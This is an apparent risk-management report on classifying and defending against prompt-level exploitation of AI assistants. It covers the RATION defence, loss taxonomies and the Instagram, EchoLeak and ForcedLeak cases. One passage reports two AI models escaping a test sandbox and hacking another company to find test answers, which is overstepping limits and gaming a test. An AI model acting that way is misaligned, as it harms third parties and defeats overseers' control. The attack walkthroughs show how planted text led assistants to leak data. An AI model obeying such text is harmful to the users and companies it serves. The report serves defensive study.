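RATION, developed by researchers at the AI company Perplexity and two universities, limits what an agent can do over a whole task. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum of two emails. It also matches the request to a category of past tasks, which determines the tools the agent may use. An ordinary program then checks every tool call and blocks any that break these limits.

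The program also counts the agent's tool calls, its calls that change something or contact someone, and the tokens it uses. It tracks each count separately and doesn't combine them into one risk score. For either count of calls, it holds the next one if

n + 1 > T × 1.5ᵏ

where n is the number of calls so far, T is the 95th percentile in past runs without attacks, and k is the number of times it has already stepped in over that count. After each hold, the agent has to reconsider. If T is 8, the limit rises to 12 after one hold, then 18, then 27. A persistent attacker can therefore outlast this control, although the limits taken from the user's request never move. Ordinary work suffers a little too, because about one legitimate run in 20 will exceed a given threshold.

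Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences on four benchmarks. The table includes Tool Filter, which restricts the agent to a narrow set of tools, to illustrate the possible drawbacks of strict limits.

| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: RATION | Attack success: Tool Filter | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence | Ordinary tasks completed: RATION | Ordinary tasks completed: Tool Filter |
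|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 11.2% | 80.7% | 80.4% | 29.0% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 34.5% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 56.8% |

RATION reduced the agents' usefulness far less than Tool Filter did, but one attack in six still succeeded on DTap, the hardest of the four. The agents ran on older models, GPT-5.4 for DTap and GPT-4.1 for the rest. Du and colleagues chose these models partly so that enough attacks would succeed to compare the defences.

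Most of the protection came from the limits in the user's request. On AgentDyn, these limits alone cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. The list of allowed tools brought it to 5.9%, and the running counts to 1.4%. Adding the counts also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.0% to 63.3%.

Attackers who knew how RATION worked and could revise their text raised the success rate on DTap's telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All the successes by the two automated attacks involved altered descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trustworthy. In one case, a false billing rule made the agent report a bill of $75.89 as $80.00. Restoring the genuine descriptions before each task cut the success rate to 1.2%.

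I doubt RATION would stop the fraudster's email. The clerk's request to process the overnight invoices doesn't specify a bank account, and RATION doesn't restrict values that the agent discovers as it works. Counting tool calls also wouldn't distinguish a payment to the wrong account from one to the right account.

Du and colleagues score each defence with a formula for efficiency:

efficiency = (U − A) ÷ tokens

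where U is the percentage of tasks completed under attack, A is the attack success rate, and the tokens are in millions. On the telecom tasks, RATION scores (79.2 − 6.4) ÷ 2.17 = 33.5, compared with 23.5 for no defence. The formula can reward a defence for doing very little. On AgentDojo, Tool Filter scores 63.8 to RATION's 54.2 because it uses few tokens, even though its agents complete only 23.8% of their tasks under attack.

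A further reason for a company not to choose a defence by this score is that the formula gives a successful attack the same weight as an unfinished task, regardless of how much the company loses from each.

### Two versions of the accounts-payable assistant

Assigning invented costs to the outcomes shows how much permissions matter. Suppose two versions of the accounts-payable assistant each face 500 hostile emails a year, and each email has a 0.2% chance of success. Either version would be exploited once a year on average.

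The read-only version can read the current email and summarise it for the clerk, who does everything else. The attacker wrote that email, so it contains nothing worth stealing. Suppose 95% of successes waste $200 of staff time, and 5% persuade the clerk to pay a false invoice of $10,000, the most the clerk can approve alone. The expected loss per success is

0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $10,000 = $690

The payee version can also change suppliers' bank details. The manufacturer pays 50 suppliers $40,000 each a month, and a supplier complains as soon as it misses a payment. Suppose staff spot 70% of false changes before any money leaves, at a cost of $1,000 each. Another 29% divert one supplier's payment, and 1% alter every supplier's details just before the monthly run, which diverts $2 million. The expected loss per success is

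0.70 × $1,000 + 0.29 × $40,000 + 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $32,300

The table also shows two ways to improve the payee version. The first uses a model that attackers fool a tenth as often. The second adds a rule to the finance system that allows only one change of bank details a month, which limits the loss to one supplier's payment.

| Version | Expected successes a year | Expected annual loss | Worst single loss |
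|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 1 | $690 | $10,000 |
| Payee | 1 | $32,300 | $2,000,000 |
| Payee, with a better model | 0.1 | $3,230 | $2,000,000 |
| Payee, with one change a month | 1 | $12,700 | $40,000 |

At the same success rate, the payee version's expected loss is about 47 times as high, and its worst single loss is 200 times as high. The better model reduces the expected loss more than the monthly limit does, but with the better model alone, the company could still lose $2 million in a day. A company that could not survive such a loss should prefer the limit, or use both.

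Past losses would be a poor guide to the difference between the two versions. If attempts are independent, each version would have no successful attempts in about 37% of years. The $2 million loss happens once a century on average, so a ten-year record has about a 10% chance of including one. In a record without one, the payee version's average loss would appear to be $12,300 a year.

The percentages for each outcome are guesses, so the expected losses calculated from them are no more reliable. The worst single loss is more certain because it depends only on the assistant's permissions and the sums it can access. A company can work it out before it has any data on attacks.

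If suppliers change banks ten times a year in total and each change takes a clerk 20 minutes, the payee version saves a little over three hours of work a year. That makes the extra permission hard to justify when it adds roughly $31,600 a year in expected losses.

### When losses arrive together

When many companies use the same assistant, attacks can succeed against all of them at once, and one company's expected loss is a poor measure of that risk. Suppose 1,000 companies each expect one successful attack a year. If the successes are independent, the total will fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of years. Now suppose that any wording that works against one company works against all of them, and that attackers find one such wording a year on average. The average total is still 1,000, but about 37% of years have no successes and about 26% have at least 2,000. An insurer would need far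 more money in reserve for the second case, although each company's expected loss is the same.

Researchers have demonstrated flaws that many customers of one vendor share. ForcedLeak, which Sasi Levi and the security company Noma reported in September 2025, affected Salesforce's Agentforce assistant. An outsider could plant text through a web form for sales enquiries, and when an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry, it leaked customers' email addresses through an image link. Salesforce still trusted an expired web domain, which the researchers registered to receive the data. They showed that the attack was possible, but did not show that criminals had used it against many companies.

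Sharing a vendor also has advantages. Salesforce could close the path centrally by correcting its list of trusted domains. Stuckey says OpenAI prioritizes detecting and blocking attack campaigns quickly, and Willison notes that a central provider can monitor its whole user base for new ones. This may help later targets, though not the first victims.

One planted text can also reach many victims through ordinary software distribution. This probably happened in the Cline attack, where the altered package spread through npm without thousands of assistants having to read the same prompt.

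The evidence is weaker for prompts that make an assistant copy them into its output. In principle, an assistant could read a hostile email and include its instructions in a reply, which another company's assistant would then read. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes unsafe output passing into other chats and workflows this way, but it proposes a design framework without testing it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists cascading failures and collusion between agents among the systemic risks. Schneier and Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), argue that an injection can also persist within one assistant, because a summary of a poisoned conversation still contains it.

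Whether such a prompt would spread widely depends on how many other assistants each hijacked assistant hijacks. If each sends messages that 50 other assistants read and 1% of those succeed, it hijacks half an assistant on average, and the chain soon dies out. At 4%, it hijacks two, and the number doubles at each step until defenders intervene or few vulnerable assistants remain. These figures are invented too, and nobody has published the real ones. A company can still protect itself and its correspondents by requiring approval before its assistant sends anything outside the company.

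Large losses across many organisations at once are still conjecture. In September 2025, Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way, though he expected something expensive to happen eventually. In August 2026, he was still waiting to see whether coding agents would have the "challenger disaster" he had predicted for that year.

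## Where the event belongs in an operational-risk register

After estimating its exposure, a company has to decide where to enter it in the risk register and how to record any losses. Banks have the most developed system for this. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision divides operational losses into seven event types. A supervisor may ask a bank to sort its past losses into these types, and the bank must document how it classifies each loss. Other companies don't have to use the Basel types, but these types are a good test of whether prompt-level exploitation fits categories older than deployed AI assistants.

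### The seven event types

The table pairs each type with an invented example of a loss that involves AI.

| Event type | Losses it covers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud, theft or deliberate rule-breaking that involves at least one insider | An employee gets an assistant to approve false expenses |
| External fraud | Fraud, theft or law-breaking by a third party, including hacking | Text planted in an email makes an assistant send out customers' data |
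| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law, and discrimination | An assistant that ranks staff for promotion marks down women |
| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failures to meet duties to clients, and flawed products | A chatbot recommends an unsuitable investment |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism, vandalism and similar events | A flood destroys the computers that run an assistant |
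| Business disruption and system failures | Failures of hardware, software, telecommunications or utilities | An outage at a model's provider closes a call centre |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Badly processed transactions, and disputes with trading partners and suppliers | An assistant misreads a decimal point and pays too much |

External fraud is the best fit when an outsider uses a prompt to take money or information. The definition depends on what the third party intended, so it covers a forged letter, a stolen password and a sentence in an email. Within this category, the Basel Committee lists hacking damage and theft of information under systems security. If sending an email does not count as hacking, the loss could go under theft and fraud, which is also a subheading of external fraud.

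System failure is usually a poor fit for this event, because the examples under that type are faults and outages. An assistant that follows a planted instruction has done something its owner did not want, but it has usually not broken down. The type fits better when the only damage is an interruption, for example when planted text makes an agent restart a service over and over.

Process failure, the last type in the table, is a stronger alternative, but external fraud still fits better. The examples of process failure include misoperation of a model or system and "unapproved access given to accounts", and an assistant that pays a fraudster has certainly processed a payment badly. But almost every successful fraud gets past a process that should have stopped it. Forgery counts as external fraud even though someone at the bank accepted the forged document, and replacing that person with an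 assistant is not a good reason to change the type.

The event type depends on the attacker and can also depend on the kind of loss. If an employee manipulates the assistant, the loss is internal fraud. If a bank compensates customers after a leak, it could file the loss under "breach of privacy", a category within clients, products and business practices. Two banks could therefore file identical leaks under different types, each with some justification.

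### The ORX taxonomy and its AI flag

Many financial firms have moved away from the Basel types. ORX, an association through which banks and insurers share operational-loss data, found that firms were replacing them inconsistently as cyber attacks, suppliers and misconduct became bigger concerns. ORX's *Event Type Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2019) offers a common alternative that draws on the categories of 60 firms. It has 16 top-level risks, more than twice as many as Basel. They include both external fraud and information security, and a theft carried out through a prompt clearly fits both.

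To choose between risk categories, ORX tells firms to ask, "What happened to trigger this operational risk loss?" For prompt-level exploitation, one reasonable answer is that someone planted a prompt, which suggests information security. The other is that an assistant sent money to a thief, which suggests external fraud.

ORX's *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020) makes the choice less important because it lets a firm record causes and impacts separately from the event. In this structure, which risk managers call a bow tie, several causes lead to one event and several impacts follow from it. A firm can also attach labels, which ORX calls flags, to a loss of any type. One flag marks losses that involve AI or machine learning.

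Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk* reports that most banks are adding AI risks to their existing categories instead of creating a new category. It also lists prompt injection among the risks that do not fit naturally into any of ORX's top-level categories.

That second finding seems overstated. Deloitte itself describes prompt injection as a new way to attack a bank and discusses it alongside firewalls and other cyber security controls, which suggests that information security is a reasonable category for it. The bigger difficulty is that prompt injection fits several categories at once. The AI flag helps, but it is so broad that it also covers a credit model that misjudges borrowers and a chatbot that invents a refund policy, so a bank could not use the flagged total to work out how much it had lost to prompt injection.

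### What supervisors have said

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for banks in the EU, faced a similar problem with cyber attacks. In June 2024 it proposed separate categories for cyber losses. Some respondents objected that banks would struggle to distinguish losses caused by an attack from those caused by a system failure, and suggested marking cyber losses with a flag instead.

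The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Draft regulatory technical standards on establishing a risk taxonomy on operational risk* (2025) keeps the seven Basel event types, divides them into 26 categories and adds a flag for cyber attacks. A bank must give each loss a single event type, choosing the most relevant if several fit, and add every flag that applies. According to ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025), firms that already use the ORX categories in full can largely work out the EBA categories from them.

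Under these rules, money stolen through a prompt would go into one of the fraud categories within external fraud. Stolen data would go into another external fraud category, data theft and manipulation, which covers theft by any means. The cyber flag should apply in both cases, because the EU's definition of a cyber attack includes attempts to use an asset without authorisation, even if the attacker doesn't break in.

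The EBA mentions AI only in its category for faulty models, noting that an error due to an AI system could count as model risk. That category fits an assistant that makes a mistake on its own better than one that an outsider has manipulated. WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* reports that experts expect the taxonomy's flags to help banks track AI losses, but none of the flags is specific to AI, so a bank that wants to count these losses separately would need its own label. A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026) reports that the EU has since published final rules on loss data and risk classification.

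The EBA considered recording causes too, but left them out of its draft because it thought the event types, categories and flags already gave enough detail to identify the main ones. This is doubtful for prompt-level exploitation. A theft using a stolen password and one using a planted email could have the same event type, category and flags, but the bank would need to change the password in the first case and narrow the assistant's access in the second.

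The Basel Committee has not created an event type for AI, but its guidance on climate risk is a useful precedent. Climate change can contribute to many losses, and the guidance advises banks to record them under existing event types. Storm damage is recorded as damage to physical assets, and a lawsuit over misleading claims about green investments is recorded under clients, products and business practices.

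Australian regulators have focused on whether firms manage AI risk at all. *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute, 2026) describes a review of large banks, insurers and pension funds by APRA, the prudential regulator, in late 2025. Most of the firms recognised that existing standards apply to AI, but APRA found that few had put governance into practice.

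Firms disagree about how to classify AI risk, which entered Risk.net's annual poll in fifth place this year. *Top 10 op risks* (2026) reports that some firms treat it as a standalone risk and others as a driver of other risks. In Australia, the Actuaries Institute and its co-authors found that some firms track AI as a theme across categories, some keep it on a list of emerging risks, and some have not classified it.

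### Arguments for a separate category

The best argument for giving prompt-level exploitation its own category is that it needs different controls. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute recommend several that go beyond standard information security, such as authorising an agent's actions individually and limiting what it can run. Readers could miss the need for these controls in a long, general entry on cyber attacks.

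A separate category could also give the risk a clear owner. *Op Risk Benchmarking* (2026), Risk.net's study of 61 banks, found that responsibility for AI risk was fragmented and that most banks lacked enough controls to contain it. The security team may assume that whoever bought the assistant is responsible for it, while the buyer assumes that security has approved it. Naming one owner in the register entry would expose that misunderstanding before a loss occurs.

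Boards would also be more likely to notice the risk. In a 2025 survey reported by the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute, under a third of respondents from financial firms said their risk register had entries for AI, and under a quarter said their statement of acceptable risk covered it. Yet 74% rated their risk management as effective for AI. Only 27 people answered for the sector, most of them from larger organisations, so these figures are a rough indication at best, but they suggest that some boards are confident without having seen much information.

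### Arguments against it

A separate category makes double counting likely. Suppose a planted email costs a bank $1 million, and the fraud team records it as external fraud while the AI team records it under the new heading. The bank's records now show $2 million in losses. For larger banks, the Basel capital rules use a figure calculated as

loss component = 15 × average annual loss over the past ten years

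The duplicate entry raises the average annual loss by $100,000 and the loss component by $1.5 million. An EU bank would not have to hold more capital, because the EU's version of the rules does not use past losses to set capital requirements, but its managers would still be working from an overstated loss total.

The opposite mistake is to move losses into the new category and forget that the old one has shrunk. If a bank records 20 external frauds a year and moves five of them, its external fraud count appears to fall by a quarter although nothing has improved. The bank could reclassify earlier losses to match, but it may no longer have the emails or logs that would show which ones involved a prompt.

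The EBA refused to change the definition of one of the seven types because doing so would have broken the one-to-one match with Basel. Its draft requires banks to assign event types to losses from the previous ten years, but makes the new categories and flags voluntary for earlier losses, going back only one year.

A more basic objection is that a prompt is a cause, while a theft is an event. Event types work only if each loss belongs to exactly one of them. A payment diverted by a planted email would belong to both "external fraud" and "prompt-level exploitation", and the definitions could prevent this only by removing some thefts from fraud. Banks have had the same difficulty with change risk, which includes problems that arise when they replace a computer system. According to survey results in Risk.net's *Operational Risk*, more than half of banks manage change as an operational risk,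 but some now treat it as a cause, citing guidance from supervisors.

The objections apply much more strongly to the record of past losses than to the risk register. Each past loss must be recorded in only one category for the totals to be correct. A register lists things that could happen, and it can have a line for prompt-level exploitation, with its own owner and controls, without changing how the company records losses. Companies still need to avoid counting the same expected loss under both prompt-level exploitation and payment fraud.

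### Keeping the event type and recording the cause

A company can get most of the benefits of a separate category by keeping its existing event types and recording prompt manipulation as the cause. If an assistant pays a thief because of a planted email, the event is external fraud and the cause is prompt manipulation. If planted text only interrupts a service, the event may be a system failure with the same cause. Searching the register by cause finds both losses, and each appears only once in the total.

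The cause field should allow several entries and a level of confidence. *Cause Types*, part of an unofficial web version of the Financial Stability Board's format for reporting incidents, has fields for both. It also has a field for whether the cause arose inside the firm, at a direct supplier or further along the supply chain. This field is useful for AI assistants because the company that suffers a loss often didn't make the model or write the software around it.

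The Actuaries Institute and its co-authors propose a similar compromise. They would put prompt injection on the cyber risk register under the chief information security officer, and tag it as an AI risk so that it also appears in a summary for the board. They argue that such risks would probably be managed less well if they were taken away from the specialists who already manage them.

This is sensible for most companies, but it assigns the risk by the attacker's technique, and another department may own the most effective control. The security team can test and monitor the assistant, but perhaps only the finance team can require a telephone call before the company pays a new account. The register should name one person accountable for the risk and list separately who operates each control.

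A cause field also has disadvantages. Staff may leave it blank, especially if it has no effect on capital or bonuses, and the board will see the total only if someone prepares it. The first results from ORX's new loss data are encouraging, though still partial. ORX's *The power of a common language* reports that many important risks, such as those from suppliers, become visible only when firms use the detailed categories and flags. A company that adopts the cause field should therefore make it compulsory and allow "unknown" as an answer.

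### The Instagram account-recovery case

In spring 2026, outsiders took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted tool that Meta, Instagram's owner, provided for locked-out users. The attack is hard to classify under any scheme because people who agree on most of the facts disagree about the cause.

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so the attackers may have had more than six weeks. According to SecurityWeek, the true number of victims could be lower, because some account owners may have reset their own passwords. The count covers only accounts without two-factor authentication, so it leaves out any where the attackers reset the password but could not log in.

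Krebs on Security (2026) described the attack as tricking Meta's support assistant. In a video that circulated on Telegram, an attacker asked the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used it to reset the password. The hijacked accounts included the Obama White House's, which the attackers defaced with pro-Iranian images. Ian Goldin, a security researcher, compared the assistant to human support staff, whom attackers can also talk into giving them access.

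Willison (2026) wrote in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* that the case hardly counted as prompt injection, because the attackers had made a simple request. In Willison's view, Meta's mistake was to give a support bot the power to complete an account takeover.

Meta's explanation barely involves the assistant. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. The Maine filing describes the breach only as "Other", which fits any of these explanations.

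The table shows how a company might classify the attack if it accepted each explanation and looked no further.

| Explanation | Likely class | Owner | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers tricked the assistant (Krebs on Security) | External fraud | The team that runs the assistant | Make the assistant harder to deceive |
| The assistant had too much power (Willison) | Process failure, as unapproved access to accounts | The manager who approved its permissions | Remove its ability to complete a recovery |
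| Separate code lacked a check (Meta) | System failure, as a software fault | The engineers responsible for account recovery | Add the check and look for similar faults |

The explanations can overlap, since an attacker can make a false request, an assistant with too much power can pass it on, and faulty code can fail to reject it. Whether the assistant was "tricked" depends partly on whether Meta had instructed it to refuse unfamiliar addresses, but none of these accounts includes its standing instructions.

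Whether Meta is right that the tool functioned as intended also depends on what counts as part of the tool. The statement may be accurate for the conversational part, but most people would expect an account-recovery tool to check that it is returning the account to its owner, and this one did not.

Meta switched off the tool, cancelled the password links it had sent, and made affected users prove their identity before logging in. The company promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar systems on its other platforms. It is easier to choose a remedy than to decide what was at fault, because an address check in ordinary code works whether the assistant is deceived, badly instructed or working correctly. Training the assistant to refuse suspicious requests would help only if the problem was that it had been deceived, and even then some deceptive requests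 would probably succeed.

The event type should be external fraud whichever explanation is correct, because outsiders deliberately took accounts that were not theirs. The attackers claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Filing the case as a software fault would hide that someone exploited it. The disagreement over the explanation belongs in the cause field, where Meta could enter the missing check as the main cause and the assistant's permissions as a contributing one. Meta could then revise the cause if new evidence appeared, without changing the loss's event type.

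Event types classify a company's own losses, but much of the harm here fell on Instagram's users. If Meta's main loss were a fine for failing to protect them, the more relevant type might be Clients, Products and Business Practices.

The case is also prompt-level exploitation as this report uses the term, even if Willison is right that it is barely prompt injection. Outsiders typed text to a deployed assistant and got it to use its access for their purposes. The assistant's instructions and code together may have allowed what they asked, in which case they did not need to make it depart from its instructions.

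### A procedure for finding the cause

Four questions are enough to distinguish between an outsider's prompt, an employee's misuse, an assistant's unprompted error and an ordinary software flaw. The company chooses the event type separately, based on what happened.

1. Did anyone's words ask for the harmful action, or supply a false statement that led to it? If not, go to question 4.
2. Did an employee or contractor write those words? If so, record an employee's misuse. If not, go to question 3.
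3. Would the outsider have achieved much the same result if an ordinary form or program had replaced the language model? If so, record a plain software flaw. If not, record an outsider's prompt.
4. Did the software around the model handle the model's output as designed? If so, record an assistant's unprompted error. If not, record a plain software flaw.

The opening question is about words because intentions are hard to establish. The EBA proposed distinguishing accidental from intentional breaches of sanctions and money-laundering rules, but dropped the distinction after respondents said that risk managers often would not know which kind had occurred. A company that has kept the text its assistant read can at least check what instructions it contained.

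To answer question 2, the company has to find out who wrote the instructions. An employee who forwards a hostile email to an assistant without noticing the planted text has not misused the assistant, but one who gets an agent to delete logs without the authority to do so has. Under the Basel definition, the second case is internal fraud even if the employee gains nothing, because the category includes deliberately getting around company policy. The EBA's definition mentions only fraud and misappropriation, so a bank that follows it may need to put such a case in another category.

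Question 3 is the hardest because it requires guessing what would have happened without the model. Companies can often test this instead by sending the same request through a version of the system without the model. The wording "much the same result" matters because an attacker might use a model for a small part of a theft that would have succeeded anyway.

An unprompted error can do as much damage as an attack. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes a July incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to a test. No outsider had told them to. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which OpenAI would record as a contributing cause.

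A company whose own assistant makes such an error would usually record it as process failure, or as clients, products and business practices if the error breaches a duty to a client. Hugging Face's side of the incident is harder to classify because the damage resembles hacking, which is external fraud, but no person set out to defraud the company. The Basel definition refers to acts "of a type intended to defraud", which may be broad enough to cover a break-in by a model, though its drafters almost certainly didn't have this in mind.

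The next table applies the procedure to four attacks. The Nx entry is from the point of view of the project's maintainers, and the EchoLeak entry is for a hypothetical company that lost data through the attack.

| Attack | Would it have worked without the model? | Main cause | Event type | Contributing causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Probably, if Meta's explanation is right | Plain software flaw (disputed) | External fraud | The assistant's power over account recovery |
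| Nx | Yes, apart from a small share of the stolen secrets | Plain software flaw | External fraud | Prompts to developers' own assistants |
| Cline | No | Outsider's prompt (probable) | External fraud | A shared cache and a token left valid |
| EchoLeak | No | Outsider's prompt | External fraud | The assistant's ability to send data out |

All four attacks have the same event type, so a company that recorded only the event type could not tell them apart. Nx and Cline look especially similar because both attacks began with a hostile title posted on GitHub, but only the Cline attack needed a model to process the title. The company can record that difference in the cause field.

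The recorded cause can also depend on who keeps the register. An employer whose developer installed the malicious version of Nx was hit by malware, which none of the four causes describes well. The employer should record a conventional intrusion, with the prompt as a contributing cause if the developer's assistant helped to find the stolen files.

The Instagram entry is the least certain. If someone showed that an ordinary recovery form, connected to the same code, would have rejected the attackers' email addresses, the main cause would change to an outsider's prompt. If the form would have accepted them too, Meta's explanation would be largely right, and the same attack could have happened without AI.

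## How security catalogues, reporting rules, insurers and courts label it

A company that records prompt manipulation as the cause of a loss still has to describe the event in terms that other organisations use. Security vendors use catalogues of weaknesses and attack techniques. Regulators have their own tests for what a company must report, and insurers and prosecutors rely on definitions that mostly predate AI assistants. These groups often label the same event differently, and some labels have legal or financial consequences.

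### Weaknesses, techniques and risks

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, ranks the risks that applications pose to whoever runs them. In August, OWASP (2026) published its newest list for applications built on language models, with prompt injection in first place. It had released a separate list for agents the previous December (OWASP, 2025). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the application list treats the model as a component, while the agent list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. Whoever runs an assistant with privileged access usually needs both lists.

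MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains two other catalogues. *ATLAS* (2020), last updated this summer, lists attackers' techniques and rates how well established each one is, from feasible to demonstrated to realised. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake in a product's design or code. Its entry *CWE-1427* covers software that builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions.

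EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw that let an attacker use an email to extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, can be classified under all of them. The table shows one reasonable mapping.

| Catalogue | What it classifies | Entry for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for language-model applications, 2026 | Risks | LLM01, Prompt Injection, leading to LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| OWASP list for agents | Risks | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
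| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques | AML.T0051, prompt injection (indirect), and AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage |
| CWE | Weaknesses | CWE-74, a general entry for injection (Microsoft's choice) |
| CVE | Individual flaws in named products | CVE-2025-32711 |

OWASP renumbers its risks between editions, so a company should record the edition along with the risk number. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023 and excessive agency in 2025, and it now means unbounded consumption, the risk of an attacker running up computing costs.

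Microsoft's choice of CWE-74 for EchoLeak is defensible, even though the more specific CWE-1427 existed. MITRE warns that CWE-1427 may be the wrong entry for indirect injection, where the underlying mistake can be trusting a third party's text at all. As a result, a search for CWE-1427 misses EchoLeak, the best-known case, which is not among the 19 vulnerabilities that GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists under that entry.

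Inconsistent labels may also help explain why prompt injection ranked much higher in OWASP's practitioner vote than in its incident data. For the 2026 list, OWASP combined the vote, weighted at three-quarters, with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but on the incident data alone it would have dropped out of the top ten.

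OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard on prompt injection that few clean exploits reach the databases. That may be part of the reason, but vendors could also be filing injections under other headings. Vulnerability databases also record flaws in products, so they would miss most attacks on a company's own combination of assistant, mailbox and permissions. Prompt injection's first place on OWASP's list is good evidence that specialists worry about it, but is little help in estimating how often a company should expect to suffer it.

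MITRE rates cleaning untrusted input as highly effective against CWE-1427, which is hard to reconcile with David C's argument that a model has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. MITRE's example works because the input should be a short identifier in a fixed format, so a program can reject anything else, but a program can't check an email this way.

### The EchoLeak record

The EchoLeak attack required a mailbox that accepted outside email and an employee who used Copilot. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak*, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. Text planted in that email led Copilot to put sensitive details into the address of an image. The chat window tried to load the image automatically, which sent the details out.

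The attack had to get past three defences: a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved web domains. It got past the last by having an approved Microsoft service fetch the attacker's address. Reports accurately call this a "zero-click" attack, since the employee did not have to click anything, but the term could mislead because the attack still required the employee to use Copilot in a way that brought the email into its context.

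The data at risk was whatever Copilot could read on that employee's behalf, including emails and files, so the possible loss depended on who the employee was.

Researchers at Aim Security built a working version in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which deployed a complete fix on its own servers in May. The public record followed on 11 June, and customers had no way to know about the vulnerability before then. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that no customers had been affected and that they did not need to do anything.

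SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes two optional Microsoft controls that companies could use to reduce their exposure to similar flaws. One stops Copilot from processing external emails, and the other excludes emails with sensitivity labels. Both make Copilot less useful, but a company whose staff mainly use it for internal documents would lose little by switching on the first, which removes the attacker's route in.

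Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited the flaw is probably right, but customers would find it hard to check. Checking was harder still with ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the stolen data left from the provider's systems, so the request carrying it might not appear in the customer's browser or network records.

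### How one flaw gets two scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity measure for software flaws, runs from 0 to 10. According to GCVE (2025), a database that collects vulnerability records, Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.5 (high).

Microsoft and the NVD agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network with no login, no special difficulty and no action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Only Microsoft judged that the flaw also let an attacker affect systems beyond the vulnerable one, which CVSS calls a change of scope, and do slight damage to the integrity of data. Changing only the scope in the NVD's assessment raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the slight integrity damage raises it to 9.3.

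It is hard to decide whether an attack on an AI assistant changed the scope, because CVSS was written for software with clearer boundaries. A scorer could reasonably treat Copilot and the mailbox as one system, in which case the attack stayed inside it, or as separate systems, in which case a flaw in Copilot exposed the mailbox and the scope changed.

Neither score depends on what a particular customer's Copilot could read. CVSS deals with this through optional adjustments that each customer makes for itself. Under version 3.1, if a flaw affects only confidentiality and the scope is unchanged, an attack as easy as EchoLeak gets

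score = 6.42 × C + 3.89, rounded up to one decimal place

where C is 0.56 for a high loss of confidentiality. A customer can multiply C by 0.5 if secrecy matters little for the data involved, or by 1.5 if it matters a lot. The NVD's 7.5 then becomes 5.7 for the first customer and 9.3 for the second. The adjustment therefore matters as much as the whole disagreement between Microsoft and the NVD, and only the customer can make it. Companies that copy the published score into their risk register skip this step.

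Scores also depend on who assigns them, and a flaw that most companies would consider less serious can get the higher score. A Spanish agency gave 8.7 under CVSS version 4.0 to a flaw that let people use prompts to get around the Millie chatbot's restrictions, mostly to get answers outside its intended subject. Amazon gave 7.5 under the same version to a flaw in its Strands tools that could let an outsider run any command on the machine hosting an agent.

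Automated forecasts can be even less useful for a flaw in a hosted service. EchoLeak's record includes a score from EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, the score was about 7%, higher than for 94% of other flaws, although Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak 18 months earlier.

### What OWASP's scoring system changes

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) puts the assistant's abilities into the score itself. The assessor starts with a CVSS version 4.0 score and rates the assistant on ten factors, including how far it acts without approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps a memory. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. In version 0.8, the newest edition found, OWASP combines them as

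AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

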